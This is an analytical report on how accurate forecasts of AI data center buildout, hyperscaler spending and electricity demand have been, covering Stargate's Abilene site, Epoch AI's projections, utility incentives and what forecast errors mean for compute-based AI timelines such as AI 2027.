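Abilene is the flagship site of Stargate, the program that OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced in January 2025. TensorFeed lists it as a 1.2 GW site due in 2026. Crusoe had started construction there in the second quarter of 2024, before the program was announced.

In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that the site would be complete by the end of September. In June, it expected full capacity on November 1. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* shows all 824 MW of IT power running by November 6. The site therefore met the 2026 date at its promised size, though possibly about a month later than Epoch AI had expected in April.

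OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. By April 2026 it had dropped that plan and decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site with the same developer. The actual-to-forecast ratio for OpenAI's larger plan is 1.2 ÷ 2.1, or 0.57. But Abilene will still reach 2.1 GW if Microsoft completes its part, which Epoch AI expects in late 2027. A tracker would understate how much gets built if it counted the change as a cancellation, and overstate it if it counted both companies' plans.

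### Stargate's $500 billion and 10 GW

The Stargate partners announced a $500 billion program that would secure 10 GW for OpenAI. After 22 months, about 1.2 GW, or 12%, is running, all of it at Abilene. Companies don't consistently say whether Stargate figures refer to facility power or IT power. If the 10 GW is IT power, the share is 8%. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Abilene would cost about $31 billion, or 6% of the $500 billion.

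These percentages make the program look further behind than it is, because most of the capacity in a program like this opens near the end. In April 2026, Epoch AI found construction or land clearing at all seven US sites, which have a total planned capacity of more than 9 GW. It projects that five of them, totaling about 8 GW, will finish in the last quarter of 2028. The shared date probably reflects the program's deadline more than five separate construction schedules.

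A more cautious estimate assumes that the five sites will grow at the same pace as Abilene, which took about two and a half years from the start of construction to reach 1.2 GW. The five sites broke ground between mid-2025 and early 2026, so each would reach 1.2 GW during 2028. Stargate would then have about 7 GW at the end of that year, or 6 GW without New Mexico.

According to MEED, the program's partners also halted planned data centers in the UK and Norway, and in December 2025 Oracle moved several of OpenAI's delivery dates from 2027 to 2028. The first phase of a site in the United Arab Emirates was due at the start of December 2026, too recently to check whether it opened on time.

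In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease matches Stargate's original target and is eight times the capacity Stargate has running.

### Epoch AI's own projections were also too early

In November 2025, Epoch AI published the months in which it expected five sites to reach 1 GW of total facility power. It now ranks sites by IT power, so the outcomes in the table are converted to facility power using its standard multipliers of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for SpaceXAI. The Abilene figure uses 147 MW per building. The New Carlisle date assumes that the site's chips used as much power per unit of computing in March as they do now.

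| Site | Projected to reach 1 GW | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | About 1.05 GW in late March | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Reached between April and mid-August, probably around July | About 5 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.76 GW in late November | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.81 GW in late November | At least 6 months |
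| Abilene | July 2026 | About 1.2 GW by early November | Up to 4 months |

An Epoch AI figure of 1.1 GW in May, cited by Tech Jack Solutions, also supports the New Carlisle result. The delay there is within Epoch AI's three-month margin of error, and Abilene's could be too. But random errors would have made some sites early, and none of the five clearly was. Epoch AI made these projections only two to eight months ahead, when most of the buildings were already standing.

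Epoch AI seems to have misjudged the size of Fairwater Atlanta, which appears to be complete but smaller than it had thought. In June, Epoch AI expected the site to have 740,000 H100 equivalents by the middle of that month and not to grow after that. The site now has 769,000. The estimates for Prometheus have changed too much to show whether its miss was also about size. TechSpot cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 691 MW, slightly above the latest 676 MW, and the estimate was much lower for part of November.

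Epoch AI did better on the size of the largest site. It forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and the latest count is 1.475 million, about 5% more.

Epoch AI's June 2026 projections were also more accurate. It expected six sites to have at least 700,000 H100 equivalents by mid-November, and at least five do: Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus. Prometheus has only about 77% of its projected 1 million, though. Epoch AI expected the sixth site, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, to have 990,000, but it must have less than 769,000 because it isn't among the five largest sites. Some projections were too low, including the one for Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, which has about twice what Epoch AI projected in June.

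### How long a gigawatt takes

In November 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest was SpaceXAI's own 12-month plan for Colossus 2. The site took about 16 months, even though the company avoided waiting for a grid connection by installing gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. New Carlisle took about two years, and Abilene took between two and two and a half years.

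These times are approximate because permits and satellite images can lag behind events. According to Epoch AI, a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when the evidence first shows it above 1 GW, which makes the measured time too long. If the start of construction is recorded late, the measured time is too short. No tracked site has gone from empty land to a gigawatt within a year.

### The record keeps rising, in jumps

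The record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months, while the record for electrical power doubles about every ten. Epoch AI fitted the computing trend to only ten record-setting observations, so it tested how much errors in size and date could change the result. In 1,000 simulations, growth mostly fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which means doubling about every five to ten months.

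The trend has held since Epoch AI published it in June. Extending the fitted line to late November 2026 gives about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, and Colossus 2 has 1.475 million. But this is a weak test, because the record rises only when a large block of chips starts running. Earlier in November, the record was 1.11 million, about 20% below the line.

The next year will be a harder test. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Google's Goodnight site in Texas would reach 2 million. Hyperion would set a record of 3.7 million in January 2028. By then the fitted line would be at about 5 million, so the record would be well below trend even if every site opened on time.

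Epoch AI also expected Stargate's site in the United Arab Emirates to reach 2 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. If that site, Goodnight, Cedar Rapids and Hyperion each slip by five months, as Colossus 2 did, Colossus 2 would still be the largest site in January 2028. Epoch AI projects that it will have 1.8 million H100 equivalents then, about a third of the trend value. If Musk instead doubles Colossus 2 by early January 2027, it will have nearly 3 million, about 80% above the trend and roughly six months ahead of it.

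## Why do the forecasts err, and in which direction?

The direction and size of the errors depend mostly on what someone was forecasting and how far ahead. Each cell in the table gives the actual-to-forecast ratio, with the number of scored cases in parentheses. An asterisk marks cells that include provisional 2026 cases.

| Forecast | Up to 1 year ahead | 1 to 3 years ahead | 4 years or more ahead |
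|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' totals for hyperscaler capex | 1.30–1.47 (3*) | 1.64–2.7 (2*) | – |
| Companies' first capex guidance | 0.89–1.23 (6*) | – | – |
| US data center electricity use | 1.08–1.11 (2) | 1.16 (1) | 0.64 and 1.07 (2, before the boom) |
| World or EU data center electricity use | 1.02 (1) | 0.5–0.84 (2*) | – |
| Grid operators' load for the next summer | 0.99–1.06 (2) | – | – |
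| Texas utilities' total load | below 0.91 (1) | 0.84 (1) | – |
| US utilities' peak demand, 2006–2023 | – | – | 0.93 at five years, 0.85 at ten (many filings) |
| Capacity on developers' schedules | 0.72–0.74 (2) | 0.5–0.77 (2*) | – |

The peak demand row comes from *Get a Load of This* (Sward, Shwisberg and colleagues, 2025), a report by the energy nonprofit RMI. On average, utilities' peak demand forecasts were 8% too high five years ahead and 17% too high ten years ahead.

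Only two of these biases have enough cases to count as systematic. Utilities overestimated peak demand for most of two decades, and developers have opened sites late in every year that trackers have scored. Analysts' capex forecasts come close, since all three start-of-year forecasts were far too low. But they come from one boom and much the same analysts, so they don't show how those analysts would do in a downturn. For electricity use, the US forecasts were too low and most of the others too high, but three recent cases on each side are too few to establish a bias. No four-year forecast made since the boom began can be scored yet.

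### Who gains from a high forecast

A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so it gains from a forecast that justifies a new plant if that return exceeds its financing costs. For example, if regulators allow a 9% return on a $1 billion power plant that the utility can finance at 7%, it makes $20 million more than its financing costs in the first year. Sward and colleagues name this incentive as one of three causes of past overestimates. The other two are that utilities underestimated gains in energy efficiency and are held responsible for blackouts. All three push forecasts upward, so it isn't possible to tell from the past record how much each one contributed.

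The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter from the state's advocate for utility customers, makes the same charge against companies that own transmission lines in PJM. Their requests for 2030 totaled about 60 GW, compared with 33 GW in PJM's previous forecast and 50 GW in a federal estimate for the whole country. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the 32 GW requested for 2028 alone would cost nearly $1 trillion. The advocate has a stake in the question because it represents the people who would pay for unneeded lines, but its arithmetic is hard to dispute.

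Utilities' profit motive can't be the main explanation for inflated forecasts, because PJM's utilities had the same incentive in 2025, when data center load exceeded the forecast. According to Wilson and Meyer, PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, leaves new data centers out of its main planning forecast and proposes that they pay for the power supply they need. A utility that profits from building may have little reason to challenge an inflated request, but the inflation usually starts with the developer.

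Developers inflate power requests partly because they need power and a tenant at the same time. Wilson and Meyer explain that a tenant may wait to see the price and terms of electricity before signing a lease. The developer therefore has to apply for power without a tenant, and it improves its odds by applying in several places. It also doesn't know what equipment the tenant will install, so it asks for the most the site could ever need. Announcing the project early helps it find tenants and lenders. These practices make total requests far larger than what developers intend to build, even if no developer is dishonest.

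The evidence for inflated requests is strong, although most of it consists of estimates:

- Australia's grid operator received 44 GW of data center connection requests in early 2025. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre 'Phantom Demand'* (2025) judged that six of every seven megawatts would never appear, which leaves about 6 GW.
- London Economics International's *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025) compared power forecasts with chip production. The data center growth forecast for 77% of the US power market would need 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030.

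SELC, an environmental law group that opposes overbuilding by utilities, commissioned the chip study in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections*. Forecasts of AI chip revenue have also risen since mid-2025, so the 90% figure may now be too high. Even so, the method is good because it tests one kind of forecast against an unrelated physical limit.

### Why analysts and companies come in low

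At the start of each year since 2024, analysts have expected hyperscaler capex to grow by roughly 20 to 35%. It grew 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, and it is on course to grow 87% in 2026. A forecaster could have simply assumed that the previous year's growth rate would repeat:

| Year | Analysts' actual-to-forecast ratio | Ratio if growth had simply repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.30 | about 1.6 |
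| 2025 | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| 2026 (provisional) | 1.47 | 1.08 |

This crude rule beat the analysts in 2025 and 2026. It did worse in 2024 because spending had fallen slightly the year before and the rule didn't predict the upturn. Analysts seem to assume that unusual growth will soon return to normal, which makes their forecasts less accurate in every year of a boom but would help them in the year the boom ends.

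Analysts also stay close to what companies tell them. Most of their error for 2026 became clear as soon as three companies published their plans. Analysts have good reason to be cautious, since a wrong forecast of twice the company guidance would stand out more than a wrong forecast that repeated it. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove the motive.

Companies seem to be cautious too. If their first guidance were a best guess, they would cut it about as often as they raise it, but since 2025 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have only raised theirs. Caution doesn't explain every increase, though. Amazon raised its guidance in 2026 to cover a rise in memory prices it had not foreseen.

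### Underestimated delays and fixed technology

Planners who allow too little time for construction will forecast too much capacity for any given date. The size of the error depends on how fast the industry is growing. If developers' annual additions grow 30% a year and every site opens nine months late, the ratio for each year is

1 ÷ 1.3^0.75 ≈ 0.82

If additions grow 60% a year, the same nine-month delay gives a ratio of 0.70. So a constant delay produces a larger error when growth is faster, and the shortfall lasts until growth slows.

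Forecasters know that projects run late, but not how late. The World Resources Institute cites an analysis in which power constraints added 24 to 72 months to construction. Wilson and Meyer found that utility forecasters have little confidence in the dates on customers' applications and somewhat more in the dates in signed contracts. In Grant County, Washington, several hundred megawatts may come online as much as seven years late, because much of the land is federal and transmission line permits take a long time. Developers have little reason to publish a date that allows for such delays, since a later date makes a site less attractive to tenants.

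Modelers who hold technology fixed can forecast too high or too low. EPA's 2007 projection was too high partly for this reason, and LBNL's 2016 model missed the growth that came from AI servers. Many of today's forecasts have the same weakness. Manickaraj and colleagues collected 15 growth forecasts and found that fewer than seven explicitly allowed for better technology. Sward and colleagues point out that data centers replace hardware about every two years, while a new power plant can take ten. A plan based on today's chips could therefore be several generations out of date when the plant opens.

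*Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) adds that forecasts based on chip shipments contain very little information about the work the chips do. Without that information, a modeler can't tell whether more efficient AI queries will save electricity or just lead people to make more of them. This is a reason to widen a forecast's range, but not to move it up or down.

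### Agreement among forecasts is weak evidence

Many forecasts rest on the same data. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) shows that the agency relies on IDC for data on how much equipment is in use and how it operates. IDC also supplies LBNL, so an error in its counts would affect both the IEA's and LBNL's figures, even if those figures agree.

Other researchers use published forecasts as inputs. Manickaraj and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of data center growth in the Southeast, but drew the growth rates for every run from the same 15 forecasts by only seven organizations. The IEA and LBNL supplied six of the 15. Running more simulations can't correct an error that those forecasts share. Forecasters also position their estimates relative to each other's. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) describes the firm's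 own 2025 estimate as middle-of-the-road. It also finds that newer estimates tend to be higher, so an average of all published estimates will lag behind the latest data.

Some checks look more independent than they are. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects that six large companies will use 239 to 295 TWh in 2030. It supports this with a figure of 265 TWh derived from the IEA's world forecast, assuming that hyperscale sites use 70% of the total and that the six companies account for 40% of hyperscale use. If their share were 50%, the check would give 331 TWh, which is outside the range. Likewise, WRI's article repeats the London Economics finding about chips, but as a claim about all announced data centers, so the two sources are not separate evidence.

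Utilities' errors are also connected. Wilson and Meyer point out that duplicate requests and tight supply chains affect many utilities at once, so small errors in each forecast can add up to a large national error. Some of the market analysts whose totals are used to check utilities' forecasts also rely on data that utilities publish.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose ten forecasters each typically miss by 20%. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the ten typically misses by 6%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average misses by about 15%:

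20% × √((1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10) ≈ 15%

Adding a hundred more such forecasters would only reduce this to about 14%.

Wide disagreement among forecasts can also mislead, because some of it comes from old extrapolations that researchers keep citing. IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use* found that the highest published projection of world data center energy use in 2030, at nearly 8,000 TWh, was almost 40 times the lowest, which was a little above 200 TWh. Mytton notes in *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates* that one paper's poor estimates were still circulating when the paper reached 600 citations.

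### From a chip forecast to a headline

LBNL's 2030 forecast shows how a number changes on its way to the public:

1. IDC's analysts forecast shipments of AI chips, using reports from server makers and data on chip and memory production.
2. Smith and colleagues at LBNL convert the chips into servers. IDC's forecast of total server shipments stops at 2029, so they extend its growth rates by a year.
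3. Their model turns the equipment into electricity use, 649 TWh in 2030.
4. They divide by a national total from NERC, the organization that oversees grid reliability, and get 11.8% of US electricity.
5. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reported the result for E&E News.

The headline greatly understates the forecast growth in electricity use. Use is forecast to rise to 3.4 times its 2024 level, while data centers' share of US electricity somewhat more than doubles, as the article itself explains. Eighteen months earlier, The Star's *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024) covered LBNL's previous forecast. "Nearly triple" matches the top of that forecast's range for the share, 6.7% to 12%. Anyone comparing the two headlines would think LBNL had become less worried, but its outlook for 2028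 had hardly changed.

The fourth step also depends on utility forecasts, because the 11.8% is an estimate based on server counts divided by NERC's total, which comes from utilities. Smith and colleagues calculate that NERC's total implies 24% growth in demand outside data centers from 2024 to 2030, or about 3.6% a year. In 2025 that demand grew only about 1.4%. If it grows 1% a year instead, the same 649 TWh will be 13.6% of US electricity. If utilities overestimate demand, data centers' share will therefore look too small.

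### Solar panels and railways

Solar power forecasts have long been too low. The main scenario in the IEA's 2009 World Energy Outlook had the world reaching 244 GW of solar capacity in 2030, a level it passed in 2016. The Economist reported in 2024 that for most of the 2010s, installations typically beat the IEA's five-year forecasts by 235%, which made them about 3.4 times the forecast. The IEA says its scenarios show where given policies would lead and are not predictions. Even so, successive editions started from a higher level and then assumed that growth would nearly stop.

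Analysts' capex forecasts most closely resemble the solar record. The current consensus has spending growing in 2027 and then staying almost flat through 2030. The comparison is limited because solar panels became much cheaper every few years, which brought in new buyers, whereas memory prices have risen and hyperscalers are running short of spare cash. The solar record supports the view that the consensus for next year is too low, but it is much weaker evidence about 2029.

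*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 rail and road projects in 14 countries. Rail lines carried on average 49% of the passengers forecast, and Texas data centers drew almost the same share of the power they had requested. The match is partly a coincidence, but the incentives are similar. A rail promoter competing for public money and a developer competing for grid capacity both benefit from a high figure. Road forecasts were also often wrong by more than 20%, but in both directions, much like the forecasts of grid operators, who gain less from a high figure.

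Developers' schedules also slip, as those of other large projects do, though less often than most. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Gardner found that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. The 72% on-time rate for US data centers looks much better, but it doesn't account for cost. They found the smallest cost overruns in projects that repeat a standard unit, such as solar farms, which averaged 1%, and some of the largest in nuclear plants, which averaged 120%. Data centers fall in between because builders can repeat a design but need a custom grid connection at every site.

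### Can a forecast change its own outcome?

A high forecast can lead to decisions that stop it from coming true. If a utility predicts a surge in data centers, regulators may respond with a tariff that drives many of them away. The forecaster would then not be to blame for a low actual-to-forecast ratio, because the warning had worked.

Ohio may be an example. AEP Ohio's requests fell by more than half after regulators approved its tariff, and Bessasparis and colleagues write that the drop was "possibly" a response to it. But nobody knows how many of the requests that disappeared would have become data centers.

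Some of the errors would probably have happened even if nobody had acted on the forecasts. The Texas data centers that drew half the power they requested were due before the state passed its 2025 law on large loads, so the law can't have caused that shortfall. Texas utilities also overestimated summer 2025 demand only a few months ahead, which left almost no time for any policy to drive customers away. In Georgia, the utility's expected large loads fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025. Staff testified in a state case that data centers had performed weakly because of cancellations, delays and projects that never materialized.

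Forecasts can also help make themselves true. PJM buys generating capacity for the load it expects, so a higher forecast raises the price. The cost of that capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, according to Sward and colleagues, and customers pay it whether or not the data centers arrive. High prices attract new power plants, which make it easier for later data centers to connect. With memory chips, low forecasts may have made themselves less accurate. If manufacturers planned for the modest growth that analysts expected, the resulting shortage raised prices and pushed capex further above the forecasts.

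It is fairest to judge a forecast by the case that matches what governments did. The Department of Energy (2025) estimated that if power plants close as announced, some part of the grid will run short of power for 818 hours in 2030, up from 8 hours a year now. Its press release (Department of Energy, 2025) warned that blackouts could increase 100-fold. In the same study, the department estimated 270 hours if no plants close, or 33 times the current level. If officials heed the warning and keep the plants open, the 2030 outcome should be compared with 270 hours. A miss against that figure would still be an error, possibly caused by the data center load projection, which the department took from reports by EPRI and S&P.

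## How much do these errors matter for AI timelines based on compute?

For AI abilities expected in the next year or two, errors like those scored so far would move the expected date by a few months. For abilities expected after about 2028, they could move it by years, because several forecasters expect computing power ("compute") to grow more slowly by then. Compute-based timelines forecast when AI will reach some ability based on how fast available compute grows. The compute they assumed for 2025 and much of 2026 can already be checked, but most of the abilities they forecast are expected later.

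### From chips to abilities

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) set out the inputs for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence during 2027. It starts with chip supply. Manufacturers planned to expand high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, by about 1.6x a year. Dean estimated that both would grow 1.65x a year and that computing power per unit of chip area would grow 1.35x a year. Together, these rates would increase the world's AI compute about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

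The next steps work out how much of that goes into one model. For a model trained between July 2025 and February 2026, Dean assumed a world total of 18 million H100 equivalents, a 9% share for the leading company, and 40% of that share for training:

18 million × 9% × 40% ≈ 650,000 H100 equivalents

An H100 can do 10^15 operations a second, but in practice reaches perhaps 30% of that. Over eight months, or 21 million seconds, the training run would take

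650,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 21 million ≈ 4 × 10^27 operations

Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so forecasters multiply training compute by an efficiency factor to get "effective compute". They then need a rule that links effective compute to ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures ability by the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes people.

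| Step | Usual evidence | Does it use industry forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| World chip supply and spending | Manufacturers' expansion plans, capex guidance | Yes |
| Power and sites | Announced projects, power per chip | Often, as a check |
| Leading company's share | Company plans, reported deals, judgment | Partly |
| Share used for training | Reported spending, judgment | Rarely |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Past research | No |
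| Ability for a given effective compute | Comparisons with the brain, benchmarks, revenue | No |

Dean's 2025 figures for individual companies came straight from their first capex guidance, which Google and Meta later raised.

### How a forecast error becomes a delay

Suppose an ability needs a fixed amount of effective compute, and compute falls short on the planned date. The delay is the time it takes to grow into the missing amount:

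date shift = doubling time × log2(forecast compute ÷ actual compute)

If only half the expected compute is available, an AI ability that requires the full amount arrives one doubling time late. That delay is seven months if compute doubles every seven months, as it has at the largest single sites, and two years if it doubles every two years. If more compute is available than expected, the ability arrives early.

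Late sites behave differently from missing ones. If every site slips by 220 days, the average delay ERCOT found in Texas, then with a seven-month doubling

2^(−7.2 months ÷ 7 months) ≈ 0.49

About half the expected compute is running on the planned date, but the rest is only 7.2 months behind. If compute doubled every two years, 81% would be running on the planned date, and the delay would still be 7.2 months. A uniform delay therefore pushes compute-based timelines back by its own length, however fast compute is growing, while a permanent shortfall pushes them back more when growth is slow.

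The table applies the formula to some of the ratios from earlier sections, treating each as if it described all of a company's compute.

| Actual-to-forecast ratio | Case | Shift, 7-month doubling | Shift, 2-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | Equipment hyperscalers bought in 2026, against the late-2025 consensus (provisional) | 3 months earlier | 9 months earlier |
| 0.72 | US capacity due within a year | 3 months later | 11 months later |
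| 0.50 | US capacity first announced for 2026 (provisional) | 7 months later | 24 months later |
| 0.28 | ERCOT's discount for load with only an officer's letter | 13 months later | 45 months later |

These shifts are upper limits, because the forecasts cover only new capacity. If the world's AI compute triples in a year, a third of the year-end total was already running at the start. When 72% of the new capacity opens on time, the total is

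1/3 + (2/3 × 0.72) ≈ 0.81

of what the forecaster expected. At that growth rate the delay is about 2.3 months.

With a doubling time of seven months, a forecast would have to be wrong by a factor of about 380 to move a date by five years. Even Huber and Mills's 1999 forecast was wrong by only a factor of ten. With a doubling time of two years, an error of a factor of 5.7 would be enough.

The doubling time also depends on algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5x a year, with wide uncertainty. If compute grows 3.3x a year, the two together double effective compute every 3.4 months. Losing half the compute then causes a delay of only 3.4 months, provided that algorithms keep improving at the same pace. In their model, however, a lasting shortfall also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to run experiments,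 and the delay returns to about seven months.

### Early timelines assumed too little compute

The best-known early compute-based timeline is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and asked when someone would have that much. Cotra's median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Cotra's report came out before the boom, so industry forecasts made since 2022 could not have influenced it.

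Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model sets the compute requirement the same way Cotra's method does and adds the speedup from AI doing some of the research. It first gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with updated inputs the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of about a decade came from underestimating growth and is far larger than anything in the table above.

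Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, assumed much faster growth. It projected that compute and algorithmic efficiency would each improve by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2x) a year, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2027. According to the investor site Stock Alarm (2026), the essay forecast that the largest training clusters would reach about 1 million H100 equivalents and 1 GW by 2026, then 10 GW by 2028.

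The 2026 figures were slightly low, since Colossus 2 had passed both by late November. The 2028 figure of 10 GW looks too high for a single site, though it is too early to judge. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then would draw about 2.7 GW, including cooling. If nothing bigger opens, site power would need to double nearly twice more to reach 10 GW, which would take about 19 months at the recent rate of growth. Companies can also train one model across several sites, which makes 10 GW more plausible.

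*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who runs a website tracking the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay, found capital spending ahead of his projections and effective compute roughly on trend. Revenue in March was $60 billion a year by the most generous count, behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion. That gap has probably narrowed, since Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was approaching $45 billion by May. The essay's prediction of AGI by 2027 has another year to run.

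### AI 2027 got compute about right

Most of Dean's near-term inputs were close to later estimates, which come mainly from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The January 2026 figure for world power use comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The last row uses Goldman Sachs's estimate.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Later estimate | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
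|---|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 18 million | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million running | 1.1 sold, 0.7–0.9 running |
| World AI power, 2025 | 15 GW | over 10 GW | at least 0.7 |
| Leading company's average compute, 2025 | 1 million | about 0.9 million (OpenAI) | 0.9 |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | about $16 billion (OpenAI) | 1.0–1.3 |
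| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) | 1.3–1.7 (provisional) |
| World AI data center spending, 2026 | $600 billion | about $1 trillion | 1.7 (provisional) |

There are ranges because Dean gives two figures for the leading company's spending in different parts of the forecast. The 0.9 million figure is based on the assumption that OpenAI's compute grew steadily from about 0.4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later.

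The first two rows are an easy test, because more than half of the compute that Dean forecast for the end of 2025 already existed that March. The spending forecasts for 2026 are a better test, and they were much too low, as were analysts' forecasts. But the extra spending has bought proportionately less extra compute. Epoch AI's reasoning suggests that world compute will grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring the total sold to between 40 and 60 million H100 equivalents, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million. Spending of 1.7 times the forecast would therefore correspond to perhaps 1.0 to 1.5 times the forecast compute, partly because components cost more and partly because some of the money pays for sites that open later.

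Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 also still looks reasonable. Dean expected the leading company to have 15–20 million H100 equivalents and use about 10 GW. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, and computing per watt keeps improving by about a third a year, OpenAI would have about 19 million H100 equivalents. However, this only compares two forecasts, and OpenAI's partners have been late with several of its sites.

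### Errors further down the chain are larger

*AI 2027* was less accurate about what companies did with their compute than about how much they had. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they said it was hard to rule out that one had because companies no longer disclose these figures.

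Part of the explanation is that serving users took more of the compute than Dean assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* shows OpenAI's 2025 compute split about evenly between research and serving users, while Dean had allotted 30% to outside users. Research compute also includes experiments as well as training runs. For 2025, Dean allotted 40% of the leading company's compute to training runs and 5% to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of research compute, based on an Epoch AI analysis that found most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments.

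The two estimates of training compute differ by at least a factor of four, and probably use different definitions of a training run. If Dean's is the wrong one, training compute is two doublings behind, or 14 months if it doubles every seven months. That is a longer delay than any error in the industry inputs for 2025 would cause. The difference matters less in models that extrapolate past progress, because a share that stays constant at a tenth does not change the growth rate.

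AI capabilities were behind the schedule in *AI 2027* even though compute was not. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model scored 74.5%. Averaged across all categories of prediction, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence, which *AI 2027* places in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This added six months to a year, which at the late end of the range is less than the delay from the slower pace of progress.

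In August 2026, they and Brendan Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The estimate rose partly because of new evidence and partly because they stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions.

### What happens when growth slows

The largest disagreements about compute concern the years after 2028, for which no industry forecast can yet be scored. Epoch AI's 2024 study examined whether scaling could continue to 2030. Its later report, *AI 2030*, concludes that it probably will, because enough money, chips, data and power can be found. The report treats a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons the trend might break.

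Epoch AI also argued in 2025 that longer lead times would slow compute growth. A company can buy chips in about half a year, but a very large data center takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and seeing a return, and investors want returns before they pay for the next step. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.2x a year, as Epoch AI assumed, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to 2035.

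That slowdown has not started yet. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, so spending is growing faster than the 2.2x Epoch AI extrapolated. This means the argument's starting point was too low, but the argument could still hold because it is about much larger sums.

Training runs may also stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that the time companies spend training a leading model has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. On that trend, companies would reach the limit around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, a seven-month doubling time for training compute would become about ten and a half months, unless companies trained on more chips to compensate.

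Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to abilities. They start from two observations, that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates from about 2019 to 2025. They assume that algorithms improve only as fast as experiments allow. The result is a simple proportion:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

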